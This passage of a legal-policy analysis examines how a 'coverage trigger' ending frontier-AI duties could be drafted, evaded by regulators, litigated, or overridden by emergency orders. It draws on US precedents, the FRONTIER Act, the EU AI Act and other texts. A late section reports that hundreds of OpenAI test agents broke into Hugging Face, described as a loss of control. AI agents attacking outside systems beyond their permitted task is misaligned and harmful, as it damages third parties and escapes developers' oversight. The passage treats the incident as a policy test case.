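Under the first clause, thirty developers could pass the threshold and all of them would keep their duties until the Secretary made a finding. The second clause is self-executing, so the obligations end when the number of developers actually exceeds the limit, and the Secretary's count is only evidence of that number. If the Secretary published a count of 19 and the true number was 21, a developer fined the next year could defend itself by proving the mistake.

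A purely self-executing clause leaves companies unsure whether the rule still applies to them, because developers report their compute confidentially and none of them can work out how many developers or models are covered. Cautious companies would keep complying, while bolder ones would stop based on a guess. A sensible compromise is to require the agency to publish the count by a fixed date and to treat that number as correct unless a court changes it. Companies would then know whether the rule applies, but officials could still cause trouble by publishing late.

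American courts have allowed both kinds of clause for two centuries. In 1810 Congress passed a law that would revive a ban on British trade if the President proclaimed that France had stopped interfering with American shipping and Britain had not. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *The Brig Aurora* (1813). In *Field v. Clark* (1892) it upheld a tariff law that told the President to suspend duty-free imports of sugar, coffee and other goods from any country whose own tariffs he considered unfair. The Court reasoned that Congress had decided what should happen, and the President only had to determine whether the condition held. In *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928) the Court went further and let the President adjust tariffs to equalize production costs at home and abroad, because Congress had supplied an "intelligible principle" to guide him.

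A coverage trigger should easily survive a challenge under the rule against delegating legislative power. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that the Supreme Court has used that rule to strike down statutes only twice, both times in 1935. The Court kept its existing test in June 2025, but some justices want a stricter one, under which Congress would make all the important policy decisions and agencies would only fill in details. Even under the stricter test, a trigger whose limit and consequences are written into the statute would be safer than letting an agency set the threshold, because officials would have little to decide except how many developers or models are covered.

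An official can make a finding on poor evidence as easily as withhold one. In the events that led to *The Brig Aurora*, President Madison issued his proclamation relying on a French assurance, and France went on seizing American ships.

### The swap-dealer threshold that never fell

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) wrote an automatic change into its rules and then prevented it. The agency regulates swaps, which are contracts to exchange payments based on things like interest rates or oil prices. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires swap dealers to register, but it also requires the CFTC to exempt firms that do only a small amount of dealing.

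In 2012 the CFTC set the exemption limit at $3 billion of swaps over 12 months, measured by the face value of the contracts. It started with a temporary limit of $8 billion to give the market time to adjust. The limit was due to fall to $3 billion automatically at the end of 2017.

In October 2016 the CFTC issued an order that moved the date to the end of 2018, to allow more time to study the data and to give firms certainty. Because the test covered the previous 12 months of dealing, firms near the lower limit would otherwise have had to start tracking their dealing in January 2017. A second order, in October 2017, moved the date to the end of 2019, again to allow more analysis. In November 2018 the CFTC adopted a rule that made the $8 billion limit permanent. Its data showed that almost all swaps already involved at least one registered dealer, so the lower limit would have added very little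 coverage.

This trigger would have widened coverage, whereas a coverage trigger narrows it, so the case is poor evidence about what an AI regulator would want. The CFTC declined to take on more small firms. An agency that stood to lose its authority over the whole industry might resist the change more strongly, or might welcome it.

The mechanism applies much better to compute rules. The $3 billion figure was in a regulation, which the CFTC could amend. The same regulation let the CFTC set a new date by order if it decided to consider a different threshold. The statute required only that the exempt quantity be small, which could describe either figure. If Congress had written the fall to $3 billion into the statute, without a power to postpone it, the CFTC could not have cancelled it.

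A statutory trigger might have been worse policy, though. The CFTC had a respectable reason for its final decision, and the trigger would have made small dealers register for little benefit until Congress intervened.

### Redefining what the law counts

Suppose 21 developers have each trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, but two have not released theirs. If the agency announces that a developer "has trained" a model only once it has released it, the count drops to 19 and the obligations continue.

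Until 2024, federal courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* gives the example of a law on "small electric motors". In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that this included motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers objected that anything above 1 horsepower wasn't small, but in 2011 a court deferred to the department. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). A court now decides for itself which reading is better, and gives the agency's view weight only to the extent that it finds that view persuasive.

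The drafter should therefore put the counting rules in the statute, including those for affiliates and unreleased models, and give the agency no power to define the terms. This is a strong safeguard against the agency redefining them, but it fails if the bill adds a phrase like "as the Secretary may define", because *Loper Bright* still lets Congress explicitly delegate that power.

It also does not help with disputed facts, on which courts still defer to agencies. If officials have a plausible calculation showing that a borderline run used 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a judge will probably accept the figure. Fixed reporting and audit rules are the best protection against this.

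### Delaying the count

In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), environmental groups sued to make the Bureau of Land Management control off-road vehicles on land it had a duty to preserve. The Supreme Court held that a court can compel an agency only to take a discrete action that the law requires. A court could therefore enforce a duty to publish one number by September 30, while a duty to "keep the coverage of this Act appropriate" would be too vague. The court could normally order the agency to publish the number but not dictate what it should be.

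Even a clear deadline doesn't guarantee a quick remedy. In 1991 a federal appeals court agreed that the Food and Drug Administration had missed its statutory deadline for a generic-drug application, but refused to order a decision because doing so would only have moved the applicant ahead of other companies in the queue.

The law needs a default for when the agency misses its deadline to count the covered developers or models. If the obligations lapse by default, an administration that dislikes the law can end it by not counting, and if they continue, one that likes the law can keep it in force the same way. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required a state agency to set new compute thresholds by January 2027 and kept the original definition in force until the agency acted. That approach suits a definition that has to be replaced, but it would let officials block a coverage trigger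 indefinitely.

A better option is to have someone other than the regulator do the count. *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) probably rules out GAO, Congress's own auditor. Congress had given GAO's head the job of calculating automatic budget cuts, and the Supreme Court held that an officer whom Congress can remove may not control how the executive carries out a law. A bill could instead let any developer that filed a report ask a federal court to count the reports, with a decision due in 60 days. The judge would only have to apply the statute's counting rules to the filings. This safeguard is only moderately strong, because courts also miss deadlines and the filings may be wrong.

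### Resetting the number

Officials who can change the compute threshold can change how many models the rule covers. In the earlier example based on Kumar and Manning's forecast, 24 models exceed 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026, but only about seven exceed 3.2 × 10^26. If the coverage limit is 20 models, raising the threshold to 3.2 × 10^26 delays a lapse by about a year.

The U.S. House of Representatives bill known as the FRONTIER Act allows an official to raise its compute threshold but not to lower it. In a bill with a coverage trigger, such increases would keep the largest developers covered when the law would otherwise have released everyone. The power still looks harmless to developers because each increase releases some of them.

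The trigger can have its own compute threshold, so that regulators can't affect it by changing the one used elsewhere in the Act. The clause should count models above 10^26 FLOP "regardless of any later change to the threshold in this Act", and it should bar regulations from altering the coverage limit. These are the strongest protections available against an agency, because a regulation can't override a statute.

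If the legislature does want officials to adjust the number, it can require them to do so slowly and in public. A federal rule normally requires public notice and comment, which takes from several months to several years. But agencies can skip such steps for "good cause". The Commerce Department skipped a waiting period this way when it restricted sales of AI chips to China in October 2023. The legislature can forbid that shortcut for changes to coverage. A waiting period alone delays a change but doesn't ensure that the change is well founded, as the 1997 computer-export law showed.

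In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a draft of the California report, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) propose purpose clauses that limit what an update may do. One of their examples would confine updates to models that are the most advanced in at least one domain or that substantially increase a named risk. A judge can enforce a purpose clause, but it is weaker than a fixed number because people can disagree in good faith about whether a model increases a risk. Arnold and Bernardo would consider a total ban on updating a mistake. They call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy, since any threshold will become outdated.

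### Designating developers one at a time

An official who can designate individual models can rebuild the old list after a lapse. For example, if the trigger releases 24 models, the official can designate each of them individually.

Forbidding designation altogether would stop this, but it would also remove the best way to regulate a dangerous model that used little compute. The law could instead require each designation to be based on test results for that model, end it after a year unless new tests support it, and allow no more than five (a placeholder number) at a time. The cap is a strong protection because nobody has to interpret it. The protection from requiring test results depends on the quality of the tests, and an official can usually find some benchmark on which a capable model does alarmingly well.

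### Using another power

Laws on national security and emergencies give presidents broad powers that a coverage trigger doesn't limit. Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on military supply, to require reports on training runs above 10^26 FLOP. A later president could use the act the same way the day after a compute rule lapsed.

The FRONTIER Act offers a useful example of how to keep regulators from overriding the trigger, although it protects a different power. The bill lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. It makes this the only way any federal official, including the President, may limit a developer's models on that ground. Other laws don't authorize such limits unless they expressly refer to that section of the bill, and a developer can sue to stop an unauthorized limit.

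A coverage trigger could borrow this wording, but officials could still get around it. The bill's exclusivity clause covers actions taken "in whole or in substantial part" because of imminent catastrophic risk, so an official who gave a different reason, such as protecting trade secrets from foreign spies, might avoid it. The government can also put conditions in its purchasing contracts, and a company that sells to the military can hardly refuse them. This is therefore the weakest of the five answers against a determined president.

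State governments can also reimpose duties, so the drafter has to decide whether to let them. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would prevent states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. If a coverage trigger ended the federal duties but left that ban in place, no government in the United States could require any developer to have a safety framework. The ban should therefore end on the same day as the federal duties.

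A coverage trigger can restrain regulators but not a later Congress, and a drafter who promises industry more than that is overstating its effect. Congress can repeal the trigger, raise the limit or bring back the obligations by an ordinary act, and a clause forbidding this would have no effect. Congress used an ordinary act to remove the electric-vehicle credit's limit of 200,000 sales. Even the rule that other laws must expressly mention the section is only a guide to interpretation, which a future Congress can ignore if it makes its meaning clear.

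### How much discretion current texts leave

| Instrument | Who can change what it covers | Main limits on that power |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, by amending the threshold or designating a model | Parliament and the member states' governments can each block an amendment; designations must consider listed criteria |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, by raising the compute and money thresholds | No reductions; at least 180 days between publication and effect |
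| Anthropic's draft bill | Apparently only Congress | Ordinary legislation |
| The 2026 executive order | The director of the National Security Agency | The order gives no compute figure; participation is voluntary |

The European Commission has the widest powers in the table. It can amend the 10^25 threshold, and it can designate a model below that threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The seven criteria for designation include the model's size, its test results and its number of users. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider, but not until six months after the decision. If the EU added a coverage trigger and left these powers unchanged, the Commission could undo a lapse without violating the Act.

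The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) calls the FRONTIER Act's rulemaking authority "narrow", while Charlie Bullock, in remarks that thezvi collected, calls it "very strong". Each description fits part of the bill. The Under Secretary has little discretion over coverage, because they can only raise the thresholds and must try to include developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest. But they also write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, review them every year, and decide which changes to a model are large enough to require a new report. So even if an official could not stop a trigger from narrowing coverage, they could make the duties heavier for the developers still covered.

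Anthropic's draft has the opposite weakness. According to Bullock, it gives officials so little rulemaking power that they couldn't use most of the routes above to override a trigger added to it. But if the count turned out to depend on a badly chosen definition, only Congress could correct that definition. Bullock suggests that a company that doesn't trust the executive branch might write the draft this way to limit the powers a hostile president could most easily abuse.

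The 2026 executive order leaves the most discretion to one person. According to Mondaq, it sets up a voluntary regime for frontier models and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide how much training compute makes a model covered. A coverage trigger would have almost no force under this order, because the director could change the compute threshold whenever the number of covered developers or models approached the limit. The President could also revoke the trigger along with the order.

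The texts in Congress are still changing. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on July 23, 2026, and Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. On November 19, Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A federal lapse would then be much less drastic, because stricter state duties would continue.

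*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may proceed without Obernolte. By December 1 she had not released the full revised text. Unfinished bills die when a Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce theirs in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both houses and the president will be a Republican. None of the accounts of the revision mentions a coverage trigger.

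### Who can sue

If an agency wrongly refuses to recognize that a rule has lapsed, every covered developer has a good case. To sue in federal court, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. A developer that is paying for audits it no longer owes easily meets this test. The developer can also stop complying and, if fined, raise the lapse as a defence.

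If the agency wrongly declares a lapse, it is hard to find anyone with standing to sue. A citizen who fears an AI disaster can point only to a small and uncertain risk that everyone else shares. The Supreme Court said in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) that standing is much harder to establish when the government is regulating, or failing to regulate, someone other than the plaintiff. In 2024 it unanimously rejected a challenge by doctors to the Food and Drug Administration's relaxed rules on an abortion drug, holding that they had no standing because they neither prescribed nor used the drug. A safety organization that challenged an AI lapse would face the same objection.

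An official may be unable to tell whether the true count is 20, which keeps the rule in force, or 21, which makes it lapse. A developer with expensive lawyers may sue if the official publishes 20, but probably nobody will sue over 21. Fear of litigation therefore pushes doubtful cases toward a lapse. This helps a drafter worried about stubborn regulators, because the companies that benefit from the trigger will pay to enforce it. But it also means that the law needs more protection against a lapse that comes too early than against one that comes too late.

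One remedy is to let state attorneys general enforce the duties. Under the FRONTIER Act, attorneys general who have opted in can sue a developer for penalties of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues. If the bill had a trigger, such a suit would force the court to decide whether the duties had ended. If the developer had relied on the government's published count, a fine would be unfair, so the court should only be able to order future compliance. The bill also blocks a state's suit while the federal government is suing over the same violation, which would let an administration friendly to the developer take over the case and treat the developer leniently.

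Congress could also write the duties to create rights to information. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let voters sue because they had not received information that a statute required an organization to disclose. A person who wanted to read a developer's safety report could make a similar argument. This argument would help with duties to publish but not with duties to secure a model.

If a law narrows rather than lapsing entirely, the developers it still covers may be able to sue when a regulator wrongly releases a competitor. For example, if the law still covers the ten largest developers but has wrongly released an eleventh, the ten have a commercial reason to object, and courts have often let companies challenge decisions that favour a competitor. For state laws, state courts set their own rules on standing. California's courts sometimes let residents sue to enforce a public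 duty without showing any special injury.

### The attack on Hugging Face as a test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the attack began during an internal evaluation that prompted models to attempt advanced hacking, and that it involved a model OpenAI had not released.

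The attack is a good test of the objection that a strong lock is dangerous. Suppose a federal law like the FRONTIER Act had been in force and a coverage trigger had ended all its obligations on January 1, 2026. OpenAI would then have had no federal duty to report the incident in July or to let an auditor examine its controls. Officials would have wanted to restore those duties immediately, but a well-drafted lock would have stopped them, even though the number of developers above 10^26 FLOP would have had nothing to do with the danger.

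Most of this damage comes from the full lapse rather than the lock. If the trigger had removed only the search for new capabilities, and only for developers far behind the frontier, OpenAI would have kept every duty. Locking such a clause is fairly safe because a mistake would do little harm. A way to reverse the trigger becomes more necessary as the trigger removes more of the law's requirements.

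Congress itself was slow to respond. On August 24, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the committee to amend the bill in September to add rules on containing models. More than three months later, Trahan was still rewriting it. A legislature that plans to restore a lapsed rule itself should expect to wait at least that long after the next incident.

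### Whether a short emergency extension is enough

Someone who wants the trigger to be hard to override can reply that officials need only a temporary power to override it, with written reasons and an expiry date. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders show how this could work, although they restrict particular models and do not extend general duties. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. At a hearing, the Secretary must prove that the evidence supports the order, and Congress receives a copy within three days.

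Such a clause must let officials restore obligations as well as extend them. If the obligations had already lapsed in January, a power only to extend them would have been useless in response to the Hugging Face attack. The clause must also cover internal testing. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu and Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, applies to systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, so the breach might not have counted as an incident under the Act.

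The required finding can also be too demanding. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An emergency order requires that risk to be imminent. A website intrusion that killed nobody might not meet that standard, even if it showed that a developer had lost control of hundreds of agents. The bill's definition of a "critical safety incident" includes loss of control of a model and would be a better basis for restoring duties to report and submit to audits. Those duties burden a company much less than shutting down a model, which does justify a high standard.

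The hardest choice is how long the orders should last. If the Secretary had issued a provisional order on July 21, when OpenAI disclosed the breach, and a final order on the last possible day, both would have expired by December 3, when Congress had still not finished its work. To address this, the FRONTIER Act allows any number of 90-day renewals, each requiring a new finding. But unlimited renewals can turn an emergency power into a permanent one. Presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979, and the general export rules depended on the 2001 emergency for 17 years.

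A limit on renewals is therefore more important than a short first period. The clause might read:

> The Secretary may by order keep or restore a duty that this section would end, if the Secretary publishes a finding that a critical safety incident or a test of a model has revealed a danger the duty would help reduce. The order expires after 180 days. The Secretary may renew it once, on new evidence. No official may use any other authority to keep or restore the duty.

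With one renewal, an order issued on July 21, 2026, would last until mid-July 2027, which gives the new Congress about six months to act. The reference to tests lets officials respond to a danger before it causes an incident. Requiring the finding to name a duty prevents them from restoring the whole law because of one event. After the hacking attack, for example, the Secretary could have restored duties on security and incident reporting but would have struggled to justify restoring a rule about pathogens.

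Under *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress can change the legal effect of an official's decision only by passing a bill and sending it to the President, so it cannot cancel an extension by a simple vote. A president who supported the extension could veto a bill to cancel it. The order should therefore expire unless Congress passes a law to continue it.

This clause still depends on an official who is willing to use it. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, an administration that opposed AI regulation could decline to make the finding, and nobody could compel it under *Norton* because the clause uses "may". Changing "may" to "shall" for incidents that meet a defined standard would help, but someone would still need standing to sue. A state attorney general is the most plausible candidate, and the bill should explicitly give that office the right to sue, though a federal court might still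 ask what injury the state had suffered.
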